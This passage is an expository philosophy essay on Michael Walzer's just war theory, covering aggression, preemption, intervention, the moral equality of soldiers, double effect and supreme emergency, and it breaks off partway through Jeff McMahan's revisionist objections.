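# Walzer's Just and Unjust Wars and McMahan's Revisionist Challenge

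## When a state may go to war: Walzer's legalist paradigm

Just war theory is the part of moral philosophy that asks when a political community may go to war and how its soldiers may fight. Theologians such as Thomas Aquinas shaped the early tradition, and the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius began to rework it in secular terms. Most current debate starts from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer, an American political theorist, came to the subject as an activist against the Vietnam War before he approached it as a philosopher.

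Walzer recalls that opponents of the Vietnam War already had a moral vocabulary for criticizing it. They spoke of aggression, neutrality, atrocities and the rights of prisoners, although they had been taught that such words merely express feelings. Yet their accusations called for evidence and could turn out true or false. He promised himself that he would one day set out this way of arguing calmly, and the book's method follows from that promise. He takes the judgments that citizens, soldiers and statesmen have made about actual wars, looks for principles that would make those judgments cohere, and then holds people to them. He does not expound international law or build morality up from its foundations, since he says he is unsure what they are. He thinks a doctrine of human rights fits the judgments best, with calculations of overall benefit in a subordinate place. This method assumes that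 his readers share a morality. His first chapter argues for that assumption, though he concedes that the argument is not conclusive.

Walzer makes his case by attacking realism, by which he means the view that necessity rules in war and moral talk is empty. His example is the Melian dialogue in Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War. Athenian generals tell the rulers of Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral, that the strong exact what they can and the weak submit. Melos refuses to submit, and in 416 BC the Athenians kill its men and enslave its women and children. Walzer responds by turning to the assembly in Athens, where citizens had to decide on the policy. Nobody there could have called the massacre inevitable. A speaker could only have called it indispensable for keeping the empire. Other citizens could have challenged that claim about risks, and they could also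 have questioned whether Athens ought to keep an empire at all. Some years earlier the same assembly had voted to massacre the men of Mytilene, a rebel city, and had regretted it the next day. The citizens then argued over whether the decree was cruel, which they could do only because they agreed on what cruelty meant.

David Hendrickson complains in *In Defense of Realism* that self-described realists seldom hold a view as amoral as that of the Athenian generals, and that it is mostly their critics who ascribe it to them. His complaint seems fair. Refuting the generals does not refute a realist who thinks there are moral reasons to be prudent, and Walzer has to answer that kind of realist separately, when he discusses war aims.

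Walzer discusses pacifism, the other obvious rival, only in a footnote and an afterword. In the footnote he concedes that if a people can defeat an aggressor by nonviolent resistance, aggression may be a less serious crime than most of us suppose. This inference depends on his account of what the crime of aggression is.

Walzer observes that we judge every war twice, once for the state's reasons for fighting and once for the means it uses. Medieval writers called these *jus ad bellum*, the justice of going to war, and *jus in bello*, justice in the fighting. The two judgments are logically independent, since a state can break the rules of fighting in a just war or obey them in a war of aggression. Walzer's claim that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill depends on this independence. The legalist paradigm concerns only *jus ad bellum*.

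### Aggression and the domestic analogy

For Walzer, the distinctive wrong of aggression is that it forces people who were living in peace to either give up their rights or risk their lives for them. The deaths alone don't explain this wrong. When aristocratic young men fight one another for sport, nobody calls organising the fight a crime, even if many die, because they chose to fight. Walzer therefore concedes to the pacifist that an invader whom the victims can defeat without fighting has not forced them to kill and die.

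The rights at stake are territorial integrity and political sovereignty, which lawyers ascribe to states and Walzer derives from the rights of individuals. Individuals have rights to life and liberty, which he takes as given. People who live and work together over generations also shape a common life, with its own customs and political arrangements, and they have a right to go on living it. The state's job is to protect both the individuals and their common life, and its rights are the collective form of theirs. Walzer uses the term "social contract" only as a metaphor for this long process of association. If no common life exists, or if the state does not defend the one that does, defending that state may have no moral justification.

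Walzer applies the same reasoning to territory. In 1870 France and Germany both had respectable historical claims to Alsace-Lorraine. Walzer argues that the inhabitants' loyalty should have decided the matter, and most of them were apparently loyal to France. Even if the Prussian king had been everyone's landlord, he would have been entitled to collect rent from them, but not to tax them or conscript their sons. Walzer also adopts the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's view that once the people of a transferred territory no longer want reunion, trying to recover the land by force becomes a new aggression.

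If states have rights much as persons do, we can picture them as citizens of a society. People use this domestic analogy whenever they compare an invasion to armed robbery. The analogy is imperfect because the society of states has no police, so its members must do the policing themselves, and an unresisted crime endangers all of them. Walzer draws six propositions from the analogy and calls them the legalist paradigm.

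1. There is an international society, and its members are independent states, not private persons. States stand where citizens stand in the analogy, and people inside a state have only their own government to act for them. No other state may attack that government in the name of their liberty.
2. This society has a law that gives its members rights, above all territorial integrity and political sovereignty. These correspond to the citizen's security in life and liberty.
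3. Any use of force, or imminent threat of force, by one state against those rights of another is aggression, and a crime. Domestic law looks for an actual or imminent assault, and the paradigm likewise looks for armed boundary crossings.
4. Aggression justifies two kinds of violent response: self-defence by the victim, and law enforcement by the victim and any other state. A man attacked in the street may fight back, and a passer-by may help him.
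5. Nothing but aggression can justify war. A citizen may not use force on a neighbour who has assaulted nobody, however odious the neighbour's opinions, and a state may not make war over another's religion or politics.
6. Once the defenders have driven the aggressor back, they may also punish it. Domestic societies punish crime to prevent violence; the society of states punishes aggression to prevent war.

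The propositions are a baseline. Walzer thinks that our considered judgments about particular wars depart from them, and he revises the paradigm five times.

### Striking first

Under the third proposition, a state may strike first only against an imminent attack. Lawyers have read even this permission narrowly, favouring the standard that the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster set out in 1842, in a dispute over a ship called the *Caroline*. He wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", and leave no time to deliberate. Walzer objects that this permits little more than a reflex, like throwing up one's arms before a blow. Governments that fear attack often have days or weeks to deliberate, and we sympathise with a likely victim well before the last minute. He therefore describes a spectrum of anticipation that runs from Webster's reflex to preventive war,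 a freely chosen attack in response to a distant danger.

The classic defence of preventive war appeals to the balance of power. Francis Bacon advised rulers to keep watch so that no neighbour became a greater threat by gaining territory or trade, and he counted well-founded fear as a lawful cause of war. Walzer reduces the argument to two claims: the balance protects the liberties of Europe and so is worth some sacrifice, and a war fought early, before the balance tips, requires less sacrifice than one fought late. A utilitarian might reply that states which believe both claims will fight innumerable wars, since power is always shifting. Walzer finds the reply plausible but does not rely on it, because nobody could do the calculation, which requires knowing how wars that never happened would have gone.

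Walzer's own reason for rejecting preventive war concerns the people it kills. Unlike soldiers massed for an invasion, who are already instruments of someone's aggressive design, the soldiers attacked in a preventive war were going about legitimate business, and the hostility that is supposed to justify killing them is only predicted. A state may respond with force only when someone is threatening it, and a neighbour's growth in power is not enough to count as a threat. In 1700 the Spanish throne passed by invitation to a grandson of Louis XIV of France, and a British-led alliance went to war to stop what it took to be Louis's plan to dominate Europe. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel based his criteria for legitimate prevention on this case: a neighbour with a record of rapacity and ambition, a formidable gain in power, and a refusal to give assurances. He then admitted that events had shown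 the allies to be too suspicious. In a 2006 preface, Walzer applied his ban on preventive war to the American invasion of Iraq, though he would allow limited force short of war against such a regime.

So Walzer draws the line between the two ends, at what he calls sufficient threat. It has three parts: a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent dangerous, and circumstances in which doing anything other than fighting greatly magnifies the risk. Alliances, mobilisations, troop movements and blockades sometimes qualify, depending on the context, but boasting, insults and ordinary arms races do not.

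Walzer's test case is the Six Day War of 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours. In mid-May Soviet officials spread reports that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border, which United Nations observers on the scene found to be false. Egypt nevertheless placed its forces on maximum alert on 14 May and began a build-up in the Sinai. Four days later it expelled the United Nations force from the Sinai and the Gaza Strip. On 22 May President Nasser announced the closure of the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, which Israel had said since the Suez War of 1956 it would treat as a cause for war. On 29 May he declared that if war came, Egypt's goal would be the destruction of Israel. Jordan signed a treaty on 30 May that put its army under Egyptian command in the event of war. Syria had already made a similar agreement, and Iraq announced on 4 June that it was joining. Israel attacked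 the next day.

Walzer calls the Israeli strike a clear case of legitimate anticipation, even though he does not think Egypt was about to attack. Israel captured plans for an invasion of the Negev, but these were probably for a counter-attack or some later occasion, and Nasser would have counted it a great victory to keep the Straits closed and his army on the border without fighting. Walzer's argument rests largely on a difference between the armies. Egypt's long-serving regulars could stay on the border indefinitely, but Israel could match them only by calling up reservists, whom it could not keep in uniform for long. The Western powers were unwilling to put pressure on Egypt, and waiting would have left Israel open to attack at any time. Walzer's general rule is that a state may use force in the face of threats of war whenever holding back would seriously risk its territory or independence.

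The case is difficult for the first part of the test, because if Egypt probably did not mean to start a war, an "intent to injure" has to mean something weaker than an intent to attack. Walzer accepts the weaker sense. He argues that Nasser meant to put Israel in danger, said so repeatedly, and moved his troops in ways that served no more limited goal. That is a defensible reading of May 1967, but it makes the rule more permissive, since governments also endanger their rivals in order to bargain. Walzer's *The Crime of Aggressive War* (2007) is stricter, describing a pre-emptive attack as a response to an assault that is certain and imminent. It still presents the Israeli strike as the example that did most to establish the right to pre-empt, although on Walzer's earlier account an Egyptian assault was probably not coming.

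### Interventions and the ends of war

The next three revisions loosen the ban on intervention. Walzer defends the ban with an argument from John Stuart Mill, who held in 1859 that a people must win its freedom by its own efforts. A community can be self-determining even while it struggles for free institutions and fails. Foreigners who install those institutions take over a struggle that should be the community's own. The ban is meant to protect a community's control of its own affairs, but in some situations it cannot do that.

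One is secession. When a state contains two political communities and one of them is already waging a large-scale fight for independence, outsiders may help it. Mill thought Britain should have aided the Hungarians in 1849, after Russia sent an army to help Austria crush their revolt. Walzer agrees in principle but adds two conditions. The rebels must first show by their own sustained struggle that they speak for a people, and the helpers must not expose third parties to terrible risks, such as a general European war.

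Walzer holds that outsiders should stay out of civil wars, but once one foreign power has joined in, another may assist the opposite side, though only as far as needed to restore the balance. He uses this rule of counter-intervention against the best American defence of the Vietnam War, which presented it as a response to North Vietnamese interference. He argues that the government in Saigon could not survive without American support, so there was no independent local party to assist, and that the United States then escalated until the war became its own.

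Walzer drops the requirement of self-help in cases of massacre and enslavement, because the victims' helplessness is the reason to intervene. The intervening army may then aim to win. In 1971 the Pakistani army slaughtered Bengalis in what was then East Pakistan and drove millions of refugees into India, which invaded in December, defeated the Pakistani forces and soon left. India also gained by weakening an old enemy, but Walzer accepts mixed motives so long as the rescuers act for the ends of the people they rescue. The American war in Cuba in 1898 fails that test, although it relieved real suffering, because the United States refused to recognise the Cuban insurgents, occupied the island for three years and then granted it only restricted independence.

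The fifth revision limits the right to punish an aggressor, because a state can't be arrested the way a robber can, without harming his family; punishing it means conquering its people. In Korea, the United States at first aimed only to drive the invading North Koreans back across the 38th parallel. After its success at Inchon, it crossed the parallel and tried to unify the country by force, which it had condemned as aggression when the North tried it. Walzer limits just wars to resisting aggression, restoring what the aggressor took, and taking reasonable steps to prevent another attack. He exempts wars against regimes like Nazi Germany, whose nature threatened the existence of whole peoples, from these limits. He also uses the limits to answer the more moderate realists who argued after 1945 that wars for justice turn into crusades and that statesmen should pursue modest aims instead. Walzer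 replies that justice, correctly understood, already requires modest aims, because the enemy's citizens have rights too.

### Luban's objection

Even with these revisions, a government that tyrannises its people without massacring, enslaving or colonising anyone remains protected from invasion. Richard Wasserstrom, Gerald Doppelt, Charles Beitz and David Luban all criticised the theory on this point. Luban argues in *Just War and Human Rights* (1980) that the concept of sovereignty takes no account of whether a state is legitimate. The objection has force because Walzer starts from the premise that a state's rights are only its members' rights in collective form, and it is hard to see how a regime that violates those rights can also claim them. Luban would drop aggression as the test and call a war just when it defends "socially basic human rights" and the harm it does is proportionate. These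 are rights to subsistence and to security, against one's own rulers as much as against invaders.

Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, replies that his critics conflate two questions about legitimacy. Citizens may ask whether their government represents them, and may rebel if it does not. Foreigners must ask whether they may invade, and they should presume some kind of "fit" between a people and its government because they know too little about the people's history and loyalties to judge. They can set this presumption aside only when the misfit is glaring, as in the three kinds of intervention he allows. He now includes the expulsion of very large numbers of people, alongside massacre and enslavement, as grounds for intervention. The right to rebel also includes the right not to rebel, or to wait, and an army that invades to liberate a people takes that decision away from them.

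Walzer and Luban disagree about Nicaragua. In September 1978 the Somoza government beat back the Sandinista rebels, and Luban believed that foreigners should have intervened. Walzer points out that the rebels then regrouped, bargained with other opponents of the regime to build a broader front, and had to make commitments about the kind of government they would set up. They won in the summer of 1979. Intervention in 1978 would have cut the bargaining short and let outsiders choose who took power. The example supports Walzer, though the delay is easier to defend knowing that the rebellion succeeded.

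Walzer also invents a case without the distractions of bloodshed and uncertainty. Suppose Algeria has a repressive religious dictatorship with deep local roots, and Sweden has a chemical that, if slipped into the water supply, would painlessly turn all Algerians into Swedish social democrats. He is certain that Sweden should not use it, and concludes that a people's historic religion and politics have a value that outsiders may not override. This conclusion goes further than the example supports, because the chemical would change the mind of every Algerian, including the dissidents, and anyone who cares about individual rights can condemn it on that ground alone. Luban proposed protecting people from their rulers, which would not alter their convictions.

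In his rejoinder, *The Romance of the Nation State*, Luban attacks the presumption of fit itself. He calls the unified nation-state a myth that glosses over class conflict, violence and repression. If he is right, "the people" whose common life the border protects may largely be the winners of earlier fights. Walzer partly answers this by arguing that armies and police come from the society around them and will not fight for long for a regime with no social support. But a regime can have the support of some people while terrorizing the rest, and Walzer admits that in a civil war nobody can measure which side the majority is on. He takes this ignorance as a reason to stay out, but someone who gives more weight to the victims could take it as a reason to ignore the question of fit and look at what the regime is doing to them.

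By 2007 Walzer had softened his position somewhat, writing in *The Crime of Aggressive War* that our judgment of an invasion depends more on the moral value of the invaded state than on the fact that troops crossed its border. Iraq under Saddam Hussein, he argues, had no common life for the state to protect. He concludes that the American attack of 2003 was not aggression but was still unjust, because it put Iraqis at risk when no massacre was under way or imminent. Luban could accept that kind of reason, since his own definition requires a war to be proportionate. They still disagree about whether to weigh the risk case by case or to keep a rule that forbids such a war unless a massacre has begun or is imminent.

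## How soldiers may fight: equality, civilian immunity and supreme emergency

Walzer's limits on going to war leave open what soldiers may do once a war has begun. The doctrine he calls "war is hell" makes the answer depend entirely on who started the war, so that soldiers with a just cause may do anything that helps them win. His example is the Union general William Tecumseh Sherman, who forced the inhabitants out of Atlanta and burned the city during the American Civil War. When the aldermen and the Confederate commander protested, Sherman answered that war is cruelty and that the people who had brought it on the country deserved to be cursed. Walzer notices that Sherman did not rely on the doctrine entirely. Sherman also argued that moving the townspeople out was more humane than fighting around them, and he would hardly have needed that defence if he had owed them nothing.

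### The moral equality of soldiers

Because Walzer judges the fighting separately from the decision to go to war, he holds both sides to the same rules. He also gives soldiers on both sides an equal right to kill one another. Judith Lichtenberg (2008), in *How to Judge Soldiers Whose Cause is Unjust*, calls the first claim the independence thesis and the second the symmetry thesis. Lichtenberg accepted them together for years, but the first can be true without the second. For example, an invading army could have a duty to spare its prisoners without having had any right to fight. The symmetry thesis is the less traditional of the two. According to teaching material from the Open University, Grotius and the sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria arguably did not hold it.

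Walzer does not set out his argument for symmetry in steps, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. Soldiers do not choose their wars. Governments do, and soldiers fight because the state conscripts them or because they believe that loyalty and law require it.
2. Soldiers seldom know that their war is unjust. Most accept what their government tells them, and those who only have doubts will usually obey.
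3. People who act under such pressure, and with so little knowledge, are not criminals, even if the war is a crime. They answer for how they fight and not for the war itself.
4. Soldiers on both sides have allowed their states to make them dangerous. Each faces an armed man who may kill him, and who is as trapped in the war as he is.
5. War is an activity with rules that soldiers on either side can keep or break. If only one side had a right to kill, war would give way to crime and law enforcement.
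6. So soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill enemy soldiers, whatever the justice of their cause.

The second premise has a long history. Vitoria argued that a prince cannot always explain his wars to his subjects, and that the state would be in grave danger if they fought only when convinced that the cause was just. He concluded that subjects who are in doubt must fight, and that the guilt falls on their leaders. The American philosopher Robert Nozick objected that soldiers are responsible for finding out whether their side's cause is just, and that absolving them does not encourage them to think. Walzer agrees that it does not, but replies that we can't blame people in order to encourage others unless they are actually blameworthy, and that many soldiers are very young when the state takes them.

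The fourth premise contains Walzer's idea of shared servitude. Medieval knights, and to some extent the airmen of the First World War, chose to fight and made up their own code, so their rules rested on consent. The infantry at Verdun had no such choice. They died in thousands because the state had made their lives available, and like their enemies, they had not made the war. Walzer thinks soldiers often recognize this in their letters and memoirs, alongside a good deal of hatred.

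These arguments support the claim that ordinary soldiers are blameless, but they do not yet show that soldiers have a right to kill, because a person can have an excuse for doing something wrong without having been permitted to do it. Walzer moves from excuse to permission when he compares a bank robbery with a firefight. A robber who shoots a guard who is reaching for his gun commits murder and cannot plead self-defence, since the robber had no right to be robbing the bank. In his view, a soldier in an aggressive war who shoots a defender is not a murderer. Neither soldier is a criminal, Walzer says, "and so both can be said to act in self-defense."

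That inference is too quick. Suppose a gang had forced a frightened boy to take part in the robbery. We would blame him far less than the others, but he would still have no right to shoot the guard. The danger that soldiers pose to one another is not enough to give them an equal right to kill either, because the guard with his hand on his gun is also dangerous but has lost no rights. Walzer answers that the domestic comparison fails here because there are rules of war but no rules of robbery. The equal right to kill therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise, the existence of a practice with common rules, and Jeff McMahan's objections begin from this weakness.

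Walzer has good evidence that the practice exists. A soldier who surrenders promises to stop fighting in return for decent treatment. If he later kills a guard to escape, he commits murder, even if his captors are the aggressors. Nobody expects him to consider whether breaking the promise would serve the just cause. But this is evidence for the independence thesis, that the same rules apply to both sides, and a critic of symmetry can accept that thesis.

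Walzer's test case is Erwin Rommel, who commanded German forces in North Africa. Hitler's Commando Order of October 1942 required his troops to kill at once any enemy soldiers they found behind German lines. Rommel burned it. His biographers praise him for this, and Walzer argues that the praise would be very odd if we also blamed Rommel for Hitler's wars. The chief British prosecutor at Nuremberg had argued that killing in an illegal war is no different from killing by a band of robbers. If he was right, Rommel resembles a man who breaks into a house, murders some of the family and spares the grandmother. Walzer says we do not see Rommel that way, because he was a servant of the German state who did not choose its wars.

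The example supports less than Walzer wants. We can praise a murderer for sparing someone, and Walzer allows that the intruder has a drop of human kindness. Rommel also fits the premises badly, because he was a professional general, not a conscript, and was better placed than most to know what kind of regime he served. Walzer admits to misgivings about him, and sympathises with Eisenhower, who refused to receive a captured German general because he thought the war too evil for such courtesies. The case does show that we hold Rommel to account for his treatment of prisoners separately from his part in the invasion, but it doesn't follow that he had a right to kill the British soldiers who were still fighting.

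### Who loses immunity

Walzer calls the rules that soldiers share the "war convention". It includes the customs, professional codes, laws, religious and philosophical principles, and reciprocal arrangements that shape our judgments of military conduct. He looks for it more in what people say about fighting than in what soldiers do, much as one would learn the norms of friendship from friends' complaints about each other.

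Some of these rules concern how and when soldiers may kill. Anthropologists describe peoples who fought with unfeathered arrows, which fly badly and are easy to dodge. Such a rule saves lives, but the warriors could agree to drop it without violating any basic principle. Walzer gives more weight to the rules about whom soldiers may kill. Henry Sidgwick had proposed that armies avoid harm that does not contribute materially to victory or is out of proportion to its contribution. Walzer thinks this would prevent much cruelty but does not explain our judgments. In 1943 Moroccan mercenaries fought in Italy with the Free French, on terms that gave them licence to rape and plunder. Sidgwick's proposal would require asking how much the licence improved their fighting. Walzer objects that it violated the rights of the women they raped, whatever it did for morale.

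Walzer's general principle is that nobody may make war on a person who has not, through some act of his own, surrendered or lost his rights. The French historian Marc Bloch asked why age, health or profession should exempt a civilian from his country's danger. Walzer replies that Bloch has the problem backwards, because everyone starts out immune from attack and a theory has to explain how some people lose that immunity.

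Soldiers lose their immunity from attack when they become fighters, and do not regain it while they remain soldiers. Walzer tests this harsh rule against five memoirs in which a man has an enemy in his sights and does not want to shoot. Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath and handed the rifle to a sergeant, who killed the man. George Orwell, in Spain, held his fire because the man he was aiming at was running along a parapet holding up his trousers. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant, watched an Austrian officer light a cigarette and wanted one himself. These "naked soldiers" look for a moment like anyone else, and killing them feels like murder.

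Walzer nonetheless holds that killing a bathing soldier is permissible. The soldier belongs to a class of people the state has trained, armed and required to fight on command, and bathing does not change that. Sparing him is kind but not required. Armies have sometimes made such kindness a rule. Francis Lieber's code for the Union Army, for example, forbade firing on sentries except to drive them back to their lines. But such limits favour the larger and better-equipped army, and the weaker side eventually refuses to keep them.

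Walzer also extends liability to some civilians. Workers in a tank factory make what soldiers need in order to fight, so an army may attack them if it cannot stop the work in any other way without significant risk. It may attack them only in the factory, while they are doing the work that poses the threat. They are not armed men ready to fight, so at home they are immune like other civilians. Workers who process food are immune everywhere, even if the army eats everything they produce, because they make what soldiers, like everyone else, need to live. Walzer bases the distinction on the thought that feeding people is not a peculiarly warlike activity. He cannot base it on causal importance, since a hungry army stops fighting as surely as one without tanks. He concedes that the distinction may be too fine, and it would be hard to apply to workers who make fuel or clothing.

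Military technology can change who may be attacked, as it did for merchant seamen. Under the old naval rules a warship could stop a merchant ship carrying military supplies and seize it without firing, so the crew had a right not to be attacked. Submarines could not do this without great danger to themselves. By the Second World War navies on both sides sank merchant ships on sight, and Walzer accepts that the seamen had become something like combatants. But he resists loosening the rules much further. In 1942 a German submarine sank the *Laconia*, a liner carrying 268 British servicemen with their families and 1,800 Italian prisoners. Admiral Doenitz ordered a large rescue, but after Allied planes attacked the rescuers he confined it to the Italians and then forbade his submarines to help survivors of any sinking. Walzer thinks sailors need not risk their lives for enemy combatants while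 the battle continues, but he thinks the German side owed the women and children an effort at rescue because its submarine had put them in the water.

### Double effect and the duty to take risks

Armies regularly endanger civilians whom they are not trying to hit. Catholic moralists developed the doctrine of double effect to say when this is permissible. In Walzer's statement, an act that will probably kill noncombatants is allowed if it meets four conditions:

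1. The act is good in itself or at least indifferent, which in this context means that it is a legitimate act of war.
2. Its direct effect is morally acceptable, such as the destruction of supplies or the death of enemy soldiers.
3. The person acting aims only at that acceptable effect. The evil effect is neither an end nor a means to an end.
4. The good effect is good enough to compensate for the evil one.

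Walzer finds the doctrine of double effect too easy to satisfy. A commander who does not care about civilians will rarely want them dead, so the condition about intention does not restrain him, and the proportionality condition is weak when he can weigh military advantage against their deaths. Walzer considers Frank Richards, a British private in the First World War, whose job was to throw bombs into cellars that might hold German soldiers. Richards knew that some held French families, so he shouted first. At one cellar he shouted twice, heard nothing and was about to pull the pin when a young woman answered. Under double effect, he could have thrown the bomb without warning. Shouting gave any Germans below a chance to come out firing, but Walzer thinks Richards did only what we should expect of a soldier.

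Walzer therefore rewrites the condition about intention. The soldier must aim narrowly at the acceptable effect and, aware of the evil involved, must also try to minimise it, "accepting costs to himself." Walzer uses a British journalist's account of the Korean War, without vouching for it, as an example. In that account, American troops who came under fire from a hillside would halt and call in tanks and aircraft, which killed any civilians nearby. Walzer argues that they should have sent out a patrol first, even if the bombardment was proportionate.

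Walzer limits the risk soldiers must accept to spare civilians roughly to the point where more risk would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. Free French pilots who bombed factories in occupied France took the risk of flying very low to aim better. Raids on foot would have been even safer for civilians, but Walzer does not require them because they had so little chance of succeeding repeatedly.

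The clearest illustration is the heavy water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, which the Allies wanted to destroy to delay a German atomic bomb. British and Norwegian officials considered bombing it but chose commandos, because a ground raid was less likely to hurt civilians. By Walzer's account, thirty-four men died in a failed first attempt. A smaller party succeeded in 1943, to everyone's surprise without casualties. When the Germans resumed production and tightened security, American planes bombed the plant and killed twenty-two Norwegian civilians.

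Under the traditional doctrine, the Allies could have bombed Vemork at the outset, because the plant was a legitimate target, they did not intend to kill the villagers, and twenty-two deaths were a small harm compared with the benefit of delaying Hitler's bomb. Walzer's version forbids the bombing as long as commandos have a reasonable chance of success, and permits it later, once added security has made another raid unlikely to succeed. His principle puts protecting people who have done nothing to lose their immunity ahead of minimising total deaths, since more soldiers died in the failed raid than civilians in the bombing. Walzer says that attackers owe German civilians the same care as these civilians on the Allied side, though he suspects it is no accident that his best examples come from occupied countries.

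Walzer doesn't specify how much risk "due care" requires soldiers to accept, and he acknowledges that he can't give a figure. He gives the analogy of a gas company working under a street, which must follow strict safety standards but may relax them if a neighbouring street is about to explode.

### Supreme emergency

Double effect never permits a deliberate attack on civilians. Primoratz (2010) notes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that some just war theorists treat that ban as absolute, while others would override it in the most extreme circumstances. Walzer is among the latter. He rejects a "sliding scale" on which soldiers may break more rules the more just their cause is, because armies always think well of their cause and civilians' rights would gradually erode. But he also rejects the demand that a people do justice though the heavens fall, and holds instead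 that they must do justice unless the heavens are really about to fall.

In a supreme emergency, the danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Ordinary military defeat does not qualify, however close it is, since it may mean no more than an indemnity or a lost province. A terrible but distant threat does not qualify either, while there are other ways to fight it. Churchill used the phrase in 1939, when he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway. Walzer thinks he used it too early, before the Allied armies had fought a battle.

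In a supreme emergency, leaders override the rights of innocent people. On Walzer's theory, attacking a soldier does not wrong him, because he has lost his immunity, but bombing a child wrongs her even in an emergency, because she has done nothing to lose hers. The leaders who order the bombing must carry the guilt even if they had to do it. Walzer sees some recognition of this guilt in Britain's treatment of Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from 1942. After the war the government denied him the peerage that other well-known commanders received. This was unfair, because the government had asked him to do the bombing, and Walzer would have preferred Churchill to admit openly that the bombing was wrong.

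Walzer applies the supreme emergency exception to Britain's bombing of German cities. In June 1940 British crews had orders to identify and aim at specific targets. By November, after the German raid on Coventry, they were aiming at city centres, and by early 1942 at residential areas, with the declared purpose of breaking civilian morale. According to Walzer, the bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

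The British could not honestly have appealed to double effect. Their bombers could operate effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the attacking planes reached their target. Only a third of those, or roughly two in nine overall, dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. A commander who claimed to be aiming at a factory could foresee that he would probably miss it and hit the homes around it.

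From the fall of France in the summer of 1940 until the summer of 1942, Hitler's armies were winning everywhere and Britain had no offensive weapon except bombing. Walzer assumes that a Nazi victory would have been immeasurably evil, and he argues that a leader who had looked for alternatives and found none could therefore commit the certain crime of killing civilians for a chance of preventing it. This justification lapsed once Russia and the United States had opened other routes to victory, as Churchill acknowledged in July 1942. Yet most of the civilians killed by the bombing died after that, when the remaining argument was that bombing would shorten the war.

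Walzer rejects the same argument in the case of Hiroshima. Truman's advisers wanted to avoid the enormous slaughter of an invasion, but the United States would be the one invading, because it insisted on unconditional surrender. Walzer thinks Japan's more ordinary kind of expansion did not warrant that demand, and that the Americans owed the Japanese an attempt to negotiate.

Walzer himself raises the most serious difficulty, which is to explain why a community may kill innocent people to save itself when a person may not kill a bystander to save his own life. He is not sure that he can explain this without giving communities a transcendent value that he does not think they have. Counting lives cannot justify it, since that would give large nations more licence than small ones. He settles on the view that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where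 whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable. He adds that leaders may sacrifice themselves for the moral law but may not sacrifice their countrymen. This explains why leaders feel pressure to kill innocent people better than it explains why they may do so. A bodyguard may not sacrifice his client either, but he still may not shoot a passer-by to save him. The difficulty is greater because Walzer derives the rights of states from those of their members, and no member has a right to kill the innocent.

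Jeremy Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, asks whether our enemies could also invoke the exception, and what exactly must be at stake. Both questions are awkward for Walzer. Suppose an aggressor is losing, and the victors mean to exterminate its people. If massacring a people is unbearable, it is unbearable here too, so the aggressor's generals may bomb the victors' cities. If Walzer denies them the exception because their cause is unjust, civilians' rights depend on which side's soldiers are attacking, which is the sliding scale he meant to avoid. He also describes the stakes sometimes as massacre and enslavement and sometimes as a community's survival and freedom. Many conquered countries could claim to have lost their freedom, so the broader reading would make emergencies fairly common. On the narrower reading, it is less clear that Britain's own danger in 1940 was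 enough, and the case for the bombing has to rest more on what Nazi rule meant for the rest of Europe.

Other critics say that Walzer cannot consistently excuse the bombing and condemn terrorists, who also kill civilians for a political cause they think desperate. William Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer by pointing to how narrow the exception is and to Walzer's belief that moral values are plural and can conflict. A pluralist can consistently hold that an act was both necessary and wrong. Lund also appeals to the value Walzer places on political community. But that value would have to outweigh the lives of people outside the community, and Walzer admits he does not know how to show that it does.

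## McMahan's case against the moral equality of combatants

Walzer gives soldiers on both sides an equal right to kill. In *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), the American philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that in general only one side can have that right. He expanded the argument into a book, *Killing in War* (2009). McMahan uses "just combatants" for those who fight in a just war and "unjust combatants" for those who fight without a just cause. The labels depend only on the cause, so a just combatant may still commit atrocities. McMahan holds that unjust combatants do wrong by fighting at all, even if they never break a rule, because the defenders they kill have done nothing to lose their right to live.

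### Danger, excuses and rules

Traditional theorists explain soldiers' equal right to kill by the danger they pose to one another. "Innocent" in this tradition means harmless, not blameless, so a soldier who takes up arms loses his immunity even if he has done no wrong. McMahan objects that hardly anyone thinks people lose their immunity outside war just by posing a threat. If a villain attacks you without excuse and you endanger his life by fighting back, he does not gain a right to kill you. Walzer agrees that a bank robber cannot plead self-defence against a guard. He also calls aggression a criminal activity, so he needs some other reason why an aggressor's soldiers may shoot the people who resist them.

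Unjust wars often begin with a surprise attack, and there the appeal to danger fails on its own terms. If an army is at home, unmobilized, equipped only for defence and without plans for war, its soldiers threaten nobody. By the traditional test, then, invaders who kill them in their barracks are killing the innocent. A traditionalist could reply that these soldiers would fight if someone attacked their country, but so would many civilians, who would then count as combatants too. Or the traditionalist could concede that the first wave of invaders does wrong. This has the odd result that a second wave does no wrong in killing the same people once they have begun to mobilize, and the aggressor might make even the first attack permissible by giving warning of it. Walzer's treatment of the bathing soldier suggests another answer, that a soldier loses his immunity by joining a class of people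 whom the state has armed and trained to fight. But this answer no longer relies on danger, and it is not clear why anyone should lose a right by joining an army that only defends its own country.

Walzer also appeals to the duress and ignorance under which soldiers fight. McMahan thinks Walzer exaggerates both, since some soldiers could have learned the truth or resisted the pressure, and a few know that their cause is unjust. McMahan's main reply is that duress and ignorance can at best excuse fighting for an unjust cause, not make it permissible.

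Ignorance might justify an unjust combatant's fighting rather than merely excuse it. On one view of justification, a person acts permissibly if his beliefs are reasonable and his act would be right if they were true. McMahan accepts this view for the sake of argument but thinks it covers few unjust combatants. Soldiers are about to kill people they know nothing about, so they need good grounds for thinking their war just. They also have a general reason to doubt that it is. Wars are rarely just on both sides and sometimes unjust on both, so most soldiers have probably fought for an unjust cause. This reason is much stronger for a soldier whose government wants to send him abroad than for one whose country has just been invaded.

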